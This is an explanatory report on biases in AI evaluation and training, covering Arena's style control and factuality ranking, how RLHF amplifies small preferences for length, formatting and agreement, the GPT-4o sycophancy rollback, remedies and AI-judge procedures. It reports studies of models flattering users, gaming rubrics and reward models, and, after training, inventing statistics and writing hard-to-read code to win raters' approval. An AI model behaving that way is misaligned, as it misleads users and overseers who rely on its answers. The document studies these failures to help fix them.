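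A simpler correction did worse. It averages two win rates, one for answers longer than the opponent's and one for shorter answers. The same trick raised that average by 40.8 points.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) combines the two approaches by applying Arena's style control, including the formatting terms, to verdicts from an AI judge.

### Does the correction remove padding or quality?

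An answer may lose because it is short or because it left out what the user needed, and the regression attributes both kinds of loss to length. The truncation trick is an extreme case of this problem.

Suppose model A wins 64% of its comparisons with model B, and A's answers are one standard deviation longer on average. The unadjusted gap between their scores is 0.576. Style control with Arena's coefficient subtracts 0.238 for length, which leaves a gap of 0.338 and lowers A's expected win rate to 58%. The deduction is the same whether A's extra text consists of safety warnings or repetition.

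LMSYS hoped to separate the effects of length and quality with randomised trials. In some datasets, no regression could separate them. In the lawyers' original comparisons in Yang and colleagues' study, for example, the longer document was almost always better.

#### Do adjusted rankings track ability better?

If style control mostly removed bias, we might expect adjusted rankings to agree better with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. *What Wins a Vote?* compared Compar:IA's rankings with seven such tests. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, though the differences could be due to chance. The correlation with the broadest test, the Epoch Capabilities Index, fell from 0.72 to 0.70. Also adjusting for length and features of the language, such as variety of vocabulary, lowered it to 0.64.

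This is a reason to doubt that an adjusted ranking is a purer measure of ability. But it doesn't show that the adjustment was wrong, because a model can be excellent at physics and still pad its answers. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings, which seems sensible because a large gap between a model's two ranks means that its position depends heavily on how readers regard its style.

#### What counts as style?

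Whoever corrects a ranking also has to decide which features to adjust for. Scale AI included loading time, because users tended to prefer slower responses. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from 2nd to 7th.

Adjusting for loading time removes a bias if users prefer a slow model only because they assume it is reasoning more. But the model may be slow because it is reasoning more, and its answers may be better as a result. Scale AI found that the reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on difficult requests, so the adjustment could hide a real advantage.

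#### Equal scores, unequal votes

An adjusted score also describes a comparison that users never made. In the second round of Huang and colleagues' experiment, the best agent-trained model had an adjusted score of 1,061, and a model trained by NVIDIA had 1,054. But in direct comparisons, people chose NVIDIA's model 39 times and the other 18 times, with 8 ties. Some of these comparisons involved web search, and the scores exclude those. The models may be equally good at equal length and formatting, but someone who chooses one will get its answers with their usual length and formatting.

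Another model in the experiment gave very short answers in the first round, with a median of 61 tokens. After its agent received the votes and trained it further, the median rose to 508, and its adjusted score went from 207 points below that of NVIDIA's model to 35 below. If style control removed everything associated with length, writing more shouldn't have helped by itself. The longer answers may have been more useful, or the adjustment may have been too small, and we can't tell which from the scores.

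#### No help with a single pair

Style control changes the models' scores, but it doesn't identify which answers were padded. The conversion table in the butter example was unnecessary, but the tenant who asked for an explanation of their options needed the extra detail. If both answers were longer than their rivals by the same proportion, style control would make the same adjustment for length.

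A correction for length could make the same overall deduction for a model that pads every answer slightly as for one that writes at length only when the request calls for it. An evaluator comparing two answers still has to read them and decide whether the extra text helps the user.

### Checking the facts instead

In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that takes a different approach. Arena argues in its announcement that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because good formatting and prose help people understand an answer. It worries more that a stylish answer may hide errors, so the new ranking checks for errors directly.

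Arena takes a random sample of comparisons and splits each answer into claims. It keeps the claims that someone could check on the web, such as the age of a president, and drops opinions and fiction. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins on factuality, and a bigger gap counts as a stronger win.

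A version of the Bradley-Terry model then finds the scores that best fit both the users' votes and the factuality results. By default, factuality has a weight of 25%. Suppose there are only two models, and A gets 60% of the votes but only 40% of the factuality results. A's combined win rate is:

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%

A's lead falls from about 70 points to 35. A would have to get less than 20% of the factuality results to lose the lead altogether.

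Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains why the weight on factual accuracy isn't 100%. An answer with plenty of useful information, 90% of it true, is usually better than one that is entirely true but contains very little information. Arena also admits that its fact-checking is "very pedantic". The factuality ranking is off unless users turn it on.

#### What Arena found

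Arena has checked more than 2 million claims. On the main text leaderboard, the average answer contained five checkable claims, and 87% of claims were true. GPT and Grok models tended to rise or stay level as Arena gave factuality more weight, while Claude and Gemini models tended to fall or stay level.

Across models, preference and factuality were only weakly positively correlated. Arena concludes that the two measure largely different things. A model can be perfectly factual by refusing to say anything informative, which users dislike, and a long answer full of facts can win votes despite containing errors.

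Voters may care about accuracy despite the weak correlation. They may not notice the errors, or the errors may concern details that don't matter to them. Voters also consider many other things, such as whether the answer addressed the question.

#### Answers that make no claims

A poem or a refusal may contain nothing to check. Arena handles such answers as follows:

| Which answers make checkable claims | Factuality result |
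|---|---|
| Both | The answer with the higher average probability of truth wins |
| One, and its claims are true overall | Tie |
| One, and its claims are false overall | The answer with the false claims loses |
| Neither | No result, so only the vote counts |

An answer that makes no claims can never lose on factuality, so Arena relies on the votes to penalise a model that avoids saying anything useful. This seems reasonable when factuality has a weight of 25%, but at 100% such a model would do very well.

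#### What fact-checking misses

Averaging over an answer's claims has its own drawback, because padding the answer with obvious truths could improve its factuality result. If an answer makes two claims and one is false, its average is about 50%. If the model adds eight easy, true claims, the average rises to about 90%, although the false claim is still there.

The average also gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong dose counts no more than a wrong date, and it isn't lowered by a missing warning. The ibuprofen schedule for the apixaban patient could contain only true statements about ordinary doses, and the answer telling them not to take any ibuprofen would also be true. The two answers would score about the same on factuality, so the result would depend on the votes.

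## What happens when models are trained on biased comparisons?

Style control can adjust a ranking after people have voted. But developers also train models on votes, and a model that has learned to pad its answers will do so for every user.

Training usually has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to past comparisons. The language model then answers many requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from the original model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the comparisons slightly favour long answers, the reward model may learn to reward length, and writing more then becomes an easy way to score well.

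### How a weak bias grows

Suppose a model gives a concise answer half the time and a padded one the other half. The two are equally useful, but raters choose the padded one 55% of the time. A reward model fitted to these votes with the Bradley-Terry formula would score the padded answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens next. If training finds the best trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the starting model, the result is:

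new probability ∝ old probability × e^(strength × reward)

The strength is higher when the penalty for drifting is weaker. The table applies the formula to the example.

| Strength of training | Share of padded answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 25 | 99% |

The raters' preference stays at 55% throughout. The model pads almost every answer because padding always scores a little higher.

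Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating several answers and showing the user the one with the highest score. With four answers per request, at least one would be padded 94% of the time. If the answers were otherwise equal, a padded answer would then always win, even if padding raised its score by only 0.001.

The same thing can happen when nobody has made a mistake. If 55% of users want the longer answer and 45% the shorter one, strong training gives nearly everyone the longer one, unless the reward model can distinguish the two groups by their requests.

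Real answers differ in accuracy too, and training can amplify a preference for accuracy in the same way. Shapira and colleagues tested this on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts the model's first reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the corrections. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others.

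### How much of the improvement is length?

In an early study, *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the reward gained in training came from longer answers. They trained small Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human votes on answers to general questions, and Stack uses upvotes on answers to technical ones. In RLCD, an AI wrote both answers in each pair, following instructions meant to make one of them worse.

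| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the preferred answer was longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The first two rows show how a slight imbalance in the data can become a strong preference in the reward model. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models were unsure about most pairs. When the models were confident, they tended to favour the longer answer, even on pairs they got wrong.

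The researchers calculated the last row by grouping answers of similar length and comparing the rewards before and after training within each group. The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because the model's answers became so much longer after training that few could be compared with earlier answers of similar length. The figure was 15% with a stronger penalty for drifting. The method also counts any gain from useful content in the longer answers as a gain from length.

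Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting models' answers to those of the starting models 56 to 64% of the time, compared with 58 to 63% for models trained with the reward model. The reward models seem to have added little beyond what rewarding length alone achieved.

Length alone doesn't explain those wins, though. On WebGPT, the rule produced answers averaging 118 tokens, only 18 more than before. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model raised the average to 141 tokens, but those answers won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target length by adding description.

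### A few pairs can teach a preference for bold text

In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to change a reward model. They removed all answers with bold text or lists from a training set, then added pairs of otherwise identical answers in which the formatted one was preferred.

When pairs favoring bold text made up 0.7% of the training data, the reward model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88%. In a separate test, the same proportion of pairs favoring lists raised its preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

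This experiment is close to a worst case. The answers in each added pair differed only in formatting, so the reward model could learn nothing else from them, and no other pairs favored the unformatted answer, as some do in ordinary data. But the experiment still shows that developers can't assume a bias is harmless just because it affects few of their comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models to train language models, which began to use more bold text and lists. The effect was stronger when the reward model kept scoring new answers during training than when it scored one fixed set at the start. A model can add bold text more easily than it can improve its reasoning, so repeated scoring gives it more chances to learn that formatting raises its score.

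### Where reward models and people disagree

Reward models can also favour features that people don't like. Bharadwaj and colleagues used their rewritten answers to test five features: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many general statements instead of a few specific ones). Across the five, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

Reward models disagreed with people only about 15% of the time on lists, because people liked the lists too, but more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. AI judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

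On average, these features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The training data may partly explain the difference. When only one answer in a pair used a list, the original raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The slight preference for jargon may have come from other qualities of those answers, such as expertise, which the reward model then associated with technical words.

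### Raters approve more answers, but the answers aren't better

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that human raters often didn't notice when training exploited the reward model's mistakes.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Raters had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right and ten minutes to decide whether a program was, and they earned more for correct decisions. The researchers already knew the right answers, and had raters judge the model's responses to 250 questions per task before and after training.

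| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers that raters accepted | Raters' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, model trained on judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

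The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. In the second row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. In the reading task, they invented statistics or picked misleading quotations from the passage, and their arguments contradicted themselves less often. In the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that raters tended to try.

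The time limit probably made the results on the reading task worse. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which few people could read in three minutes, so raters had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The models were also small by current standards. But the training method was sound. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the models misled raters far less often.

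### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

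Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users got the new version while others kept the old one. OpenAI says it looks at thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in its A/B tests. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy.

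OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a few testers' unease. It went with the numbers and later called this "the wrong call". The release reached everyone on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if A/B tests look good.

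We can't tell how much the thumbs-up reward contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. A thumbs-up also rates a single answer instead of comparing two. But the A/B test relied on the same kind of immediate user reaction that had helped train the model, so it was unlikely to reveal that those reactions were the problem.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that training makes models more sycophantic when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. They haven't tested this, but it fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that Arena's voters especially liked answers that agreed with them about their own lives.

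### Remedies and their costs

In the padding example, developers could subtract 0.2 from the score of every padded answer, and the model would go back to padding half the time. Shapira and colleagues prove that a similar deduction for agreeing with false beliefs would stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. However, this deduction requires a program that reliably detects such agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the program's mistakes. Length is easy to measure, but a fixed deduction for it also penalises text that the user needs.

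#### Length penalties

When Singhal and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward, training failed on two of their three datasets. On the third, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the model won only 44% of comparisons against the one trained without a penalty.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe a less obvious harm from penalizing length. They trained a small Llama model with penalties of up to 8 points per 100 tokens. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and the model did just as well on multiple-choice questions. But its accuracy on trivia questions without answer options fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The same training without a penalty changed neither trivia accuracy nor confidence.

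Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the model had replaced one shortcut with another. Hedging takes up words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher. This could explain why the answers became more confident, but accuracy fell by much more than confidence rose. Shorter answers may also have given the model less room to reason towards a correct answer.

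Developers can subtract a length penalty from the reward or multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks with length, and the choice matters. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and each token subtracts 0.001. A correct answer of 1,200 tokens scores −0.2, so it loses to a wrong answer of 100 tokens, which scores −0.1. With multiplication, the wrong answer still scores 0 and can't win by being short. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that subtracting a penalty consistently lowered task performance, while performance kept improving under a multiplying scheme.

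#### Separating style from quality

A reward model can also give two scores, one for quality and one for formatting. Zhang and colleagues trained the two scores together to predict people's choices, while pushing the quality score to be unrelated to the amount of bold text and the number of lists. The idea is then to discard the formatting score.

This cut the preference for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%. Average accuracy on four kinds of test comparison rose from 84% to 86%. Deleting every pair that contained the formatting removed the bias just as well, but it also removed 57% of the data, and accuracy fell to 78%.

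Many batches of training data had no bold text, so the program couldn't estimate how bold text related to quality, and the first version of the method made the reward model much less accurate. Skipping the correction for those batches solved the problem. The method may still undervalue formatting when it helps the reader.

Developers can also correct the scores of a finished reward model, but the correction may not carry over to new data. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), one such correction raised the correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length from 0.37 to 0.44 on unfamiliar answers.

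Lamparth and colleagues tested another correction, which nearly eliminated the overall correlation between length and reward. But when they compared answers to the same request, the four strongest reward models tended to score shorter answers higher. This comparison matters more than the overall correlation because training relies on differences in reward between answers to the same request. None of the 30 published remedies they reviewed had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without creating another. To find out, developers would need to train a model with the corrected reward and check its answers for accuracy, confidence, sycophancy and length.

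#### Matched pairs and balanced data

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to teach reward models to ignore surface features. They took pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as jargon, and rewrote the rejected answer to add it. Training on these pairs reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in accuracy on a general test.

Most of the improvement came from less disagreement over vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1). Disagreement over length fell by only 3.4 points, and disagreement rose over lists (from 12.6% to 17.3%) and sycophancy (from 40.6% to 44.4%). Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the reward models hadn't favoured lists or sycophancy more than people did.

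The rejected answer in these pairs was already worse, so a reward model could often choose correctly without learning anything about the added feature. It might learn more if the good answer were paired with a padded copy of itself.

Singhal and colleagues discarded training pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the resulting model wrote shorter answers (148 tokens instead of 257) and won 57% of comparisons against the normally trained one. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that it had learned little except length. On RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation between length and reward.

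#### Rubrics

Developers can also replace the overall preference with a rubric that rewards a model for meeting specific criteria, but a model can exploit a rubric too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model beat its original version on the rubric but lost when strong AI judges compared the answers without the rubric. The rubric rewarded covering every point more than it penalised wordiness, irrelevance and factual errors. AI judges often favour longer answers, so a bias against length probably doesn't explain this result.

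In a weighted sum, meeting easy criteria can also make up for missing a critical one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes an alternative that gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step so that a model can't easily rely on one template, but this may leave out the criterion that matters most for that request.

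### Are current models too long or too agreeable?

Many models still write too much. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (January 2026) tested chatbots on requests that needed only a brief reply. Many added background or repeated themselves, even when answering simple factual questions. When a message was too vague to act on, they often wrote at length instead of asking what the user meant. Newer and more capable models weren't consistently briefer.

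Sycophancy hasn't gone away either. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also tested 102 models from 17 companies, including the GPT-5.6 models and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave users more reasons for their view than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. Some of that support may have been deserved, but developers don't seem to have made much general progress on sycophancy since the GPT-4o rollback.

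Sycophancy can rise and fall between generations of one company's models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gave Gemini 2.0 an average sycophancy score of 1.43, Gemini 2.5 1.83 and Gemini 3.0 1.48. The increase from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5 was small by the usual statistical standards.

Penalising long answers could make models more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, perhaps because disagreeing politely takes more explanation. In the researchers' own training experiment, however, a length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy.

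There is also some evidence of answers becoming too short. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to make Claude less wordy in Claude Code, its programming tool. According to LeadDev, the instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls, which are steps such as running a program. Together with other changes to the prompt, it made the code worse, and Anthropic removed it four days later. Because this was a change to the prompt, we can't infer from it whether length penalties in training have made any released model too brief.

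## Which changes to the judging procedure reduce errors?

Asking a judge to be fair does little to reduce errors. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues told AI judges to consider only whether two answers followed some formatting instructions, and to ignore length and position. Both answers followed the formatting instructions, but the judges still tended to pick the one that sounded more assertive, complex or flattering.

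Evaluators can also change the procedure itself. The table lists the main options.

| Change | Error it targets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Order swap | Favouring a position | Twice as many judgments |
| Tie option | Arbitrary choices between similar answers | Fewer winners |
| Equal length budget | Favouring the longer answer | Rewriting the answers |
| One criterion at a time | Letting one quality colour the rest | More verdicts to collect |
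| Reasoning before the verdict | Hasty choices | Longer outputs |
| Reference answer | Missed factual errors | Someone has to write it |
| Several judges | One judge's quirks | A call to each judge |

### Judging each pair in both orders

When swapping the order of the two answers changes the winner, the evaluator usually records a tie. The swap shows that order affected the verdict, but not which answer is better.

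In another study titled *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 15 AI judges this way and collected more than 150,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, where the judges couldn't call a tie, they chose the same winner in both orders 57 to 82% of the time. On DevBench, a set of software tasks where ties were allowed, Claude 3 Haiku was consistent in 23% of pairs and Llama 3.3 70B in 89%.

Most of this wasn't random, because the more capable judges usually repeated their verdicts when they were given the same prompt again. But the favoured position could change with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench but tended to favour the second answer on DevBench, so a correction estimated on one set of requests may not suit another.

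Shi and colleagues also conclude that position matters most when two answers are close in quality. This is plausible, but the way they measure quality partly guarantees it. They estimate the gap in quality from how far a model's win rate is from 50%, counting every inconsistent pair as half a win. If a judge is inconsistent on 60% of pairs, the win rate must be between 30% and 70%, however different the answers are.

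Newer judges still vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects their choices. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders only once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by amounts ranging from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. GPT-5.4 missed the researchers' target of less than 5 points.

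### Giving both answers the same length budget

In November 2026, Zarei, Chang and colleagues published a study that tested several changes together on news summaries. Four AI models summarised 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, and four AI judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders.

At first, the models had only an upper word limit, and the longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which the judge chose a winner. The researchers then set a target length for each summary, one-tenth the length of the article. A program counted the words, reported the gap to the model, and requested another draft until the summary was within 10% of the target. With this change, the longer summary won 57% of the time, and winners were on average only about one word longer than losers.

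Unlike a statistical adjustment, this method changes the answers, so the judge compares real texts of nearly equal length. But the fall from 74% to 57% doesn't measure length bias alone. One model, GLM-4.5-Air, typically wrote a first draft only 23% as long as its target. A judge could reasonably prefer a fuller summary to one that left out most of the article.

Summaries took 1.4 to 5.1 attempts on average, depending on the model. The rewriting may also have changed the content. A fixed length budget suits summaries better than ordinary requests, where choosing the right length is part of answering well.

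### Forced choices and the layout of the prompt

Zarei and colleagues controlled for length and asked the judges to choose a winner, with no ties allowed. The article came before the two summaries in half the tests and after them in the other half. The table shows how often each judge reversed its verdict when the summaries were swapped, by choosing the same position both times.

| Judge | Layout | Chose the first summary twice | Chose the second summary twice | Total reversed |
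|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Article first | 52% | 1% | 53% |
| | Summaries first | 7% | 26% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Article first | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| | Summaries first | 10% | 36% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | Article first | 15% | 12% | 27% |
| | Summaries first | 8% | 40% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Article first | 19% | 6% | 25% |
| | Summaries first | 11% | 12% | 24% |

(Some totals differ from the sum because of rounding.)

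Nearly all the reversals in DeepSeek's 53% reversal rate favoured the first summary. A judge choosing at random would reverse itself half the time, but its reversals would favour each position equally. In seven of the eight settings, the judges favoured the summary next to the article. A judge's preferred position can therefore depend on where the rest of the prompt goes. Neither layout was best for every judge.

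Some reversals are random. GPT-OSS changed about 15% of its forced choices when it received identical prompts again with the summaries first. We would therefore expect about 15% of its verdicts to reverse after a swap even if position had no effect, which could explain more than half of the 24% in the table. The almost even split between first and second supports this explanation. DeepSeek changed only 4% of its verdicts on repeated prompts, so randomness explains little of its result.

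The pairs on which judges reversed their verdicts were barely more similar in wording or structure than the other pairs. Zarei and colleagues suggest that a judge chooses by position when it can't find a clear difference in quality, but they had no independent measure of quality to confirm this.

### Ties and separate reflections

Adding only a tie option made the judges less consistent in six of the eight settings, although it should help when a judge finds no difference between two summaries. The researchers counted a disagreement if swapping the order of the summaries changed the winner, or if the judge called a tie in only one order. With the article first, GPT-5-mini's disagreement rose from 27% to 39% of pairs. It reversed the winner in 13% of pairs and called a tie in only one order in the other 26%. Counting these one-order ties as half a disagreement gives a total of 26%, almost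 the same as without the tie option.

When given the option to call a tie, DeepSeek hardly ever did, but its reversals with the article first rose from 53% to 70%. Merely mentioning the option seems to have changed how it chose.

Zarei and colleagues then had the judges compare the summaries separately on factual consistency, informativeness, coherence and fluency. In some tests, the judge first wrote a reflection on each summary by itself, without naming a winner, and used the same two reflections in both orders. GPT-4o-mini's results with the summaries first show how the changes worked together:

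| | No tie option | Tie option |
|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 82% disagreement | 61% |
| Reflection | 63% | 36% |

Allowing ties and adding reflection together cut disagreement by 44 to 65% across all eight settings, compared with criterion-by-criterion judging with neither change. That baseline was usually less consistent than asking for one overall verdict. When ties aren't allowed, a judge has to pick the more fluent of two fluent summaries, which encourages arbitrary answers.

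Compared with a plain forced choice, the full procedure lowered disagreement by 21 to 66% in seven settings, but raised it from 28% to 36% for GPT-4o-mini with the article first. The comparison is rough because one procedure gives one verdict per pair and the other gives four.

Much of the improvement came from ties. The judges called a tie in both orders in 51 to 67% of the criterion-level comparisons, and picked the same winning summary in both orders in only 9 to 29%. They still had difficulty with informativeness, where the median disagreement was 43%, compared with 4% for fluency. People checking the verdicts could therefore focus on whether each summary kept the important facts.

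These figures measure how consistent a judge is when the order of the summaries is swapped. They don't measure whether it agrees with users, because Zarei and colleagues collected no human judgments. A judge that always chose the longer summary, or called every pair a tie, would be perfectly consistent.

### Why did another study find almost no position bias?

Soumik's study of five judges found position bias of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1 when it showed each judge two identical answers and allowed ties. But a judge that notices the answers are identical can call a tie without deciding what makes an answer good. A judge that is swayed equally often in each direction also scores zero.

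On real pairs from MT-Bench, the order of the answers did affect the same judges' verdicts. GPT-4o called 14 ties when it judged each pair once. When it judged each pair in both orders, with disagreements counted as ties, the total was 83, so at least 69 of its roughly 400 verdicts changed with the order. The same calculation gives minimums of 33 to 53 changes for the other four judges.

The two studies also used different judges, and Zarei and colleagues included a whole news article in their prompts, which could put one summary in a more favoured position. The results are compatible if we don't treat a low score on identical answers as proof that order never matters.

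Judging each pair in both orders, with no other change, lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar from 73.4% to 62.3%. When the two orders give different winners, the result is a tie, which LLMBar counts as a mistake even though the judge was right in one of the orders. The swap may only have exposed guesses. If the original order gave the right winner for half of these pairs, giving half a point for each tie would restore the accuracy to 73.4%. An evaluator who must name a winner can send these pairs to a person.

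### Should a judge compare answers or score them separately?

In pointwise scoring, the judge scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect the result. Tripathi and colleagues argue that this also makes judges less susceptible to style. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, had a model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, complex or flattering without changing the facts, and then asked the judge again. The rewritten answer won in about 35% of direct comparisons and 9% of cases with separate scores.

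In another test, both answers followed all the instructions equally well. Judges gave them the same score 85 to 93% of the time when scoring each answer separately, but called a tie in only 2 to 7% of cases when comparing them directly, even though the prompt allowed ties.

Insensitivity could explain part of this, since a judge that gave every answer 5 out of 7 would never change its scores, however the answers were altered. Tripathi and colleagues partly address this possibility by making answers that broke instructions sound more assertive. Separate scores still identified the better answer about as well as before, while direct comparison became much less accurate. But a broken formatting rule is easier to score than a slightly weaker argument. The judges were also four Llama and Qwen models from 2024, so the size of the difference may not be the same for current judges.

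Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that the better method depends on the pairs being judged. They used LLMBar's difficult pairs, where the worse answer often looks better, and 358 ordinary pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. The table shows how often each judge chose correctly.

| Judge | Misleading pairs, compared | Misleading pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored separately |
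|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36% | 52% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 78% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 83% | 96% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 88% | 94% | 90% |

Seeing both answers seems to make small differences easier to notice, including differences that shouldn't matter. On ordinary pairs, seeing both helped every judge by 4 to 12 percentage points. On the misleading pairs, it hurt GPT-3.5 by 16 points but GPT-4o by only 2. Stronger judges may therefore gain less from scoring each answer separately.

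The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* also did better when comparing documents than when scoring them, although length explained part of their success. Direct comparison can be more reliable for some pairs of answers and still magnify surface preferences in others, where those preferences mislead the judge. A developer trying to win an AI judge's votes may produce pairs of the misleading kind.

Separate scoring also requires fewer judgments when there are many answers. Scoring ten answers takes ten judgments, while comparing every pair takes 45. However, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that separate scores are easier to manipulate with text designed to fool the judge.

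Judges that score each answer separately can also have position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that some judges favour the first score listed in a rubric and others the last. Averaging over a few random orders of the score options reduced this error for most models. When a judge scores several criteria at once, the order of the criteria also affects the scores.

### PRePair and reasoning before the verdict

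Jeong and colleagues developed PRePair to combine the two methods. It has three steps:

1. The judge explains how well one answer meets the request, without seeing the other.
2. It does the same for the other answer.
3. It reads both answers and both explanations, then chooses a winner.

In one case, the user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer lists many applications in medicine, finance and other fields, and the other describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. When GPT-3.5 compared both answers together, it chose the list because the list covered more. With PRePair, it chose the vacuum cleaner because the user had asked for one example.

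On LLMBar's difficult pairs, PRePair raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36% to 54% and GPT-4o mini's from 68% to 78%. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points and still did slightly worse than when it scored each answer separately. The average gain over six judges was 11 percentage points; the 24% improvement reported in the paper is an average of relative gains. On MT-Bench, PRePair lowered GPT-4's and GPT-4o mini's accuracy by about 3 points each and barely changed the other two judges' results.

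PRePair needs three calls for a single pair, but the judge can reuse its explanations. Comparing every pair among ten answers takes 10 explanations and 45 comparisons, or 55 calls instead of the 45 needed without explanations.

The results also help explain why studies disagree about the effect of reasoning before a verdict. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning about both answers lowered accuracy on the difficult pairs for four of the six judges. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 68% to 63% with this method, but rose to 78% when it explained each answer separately.

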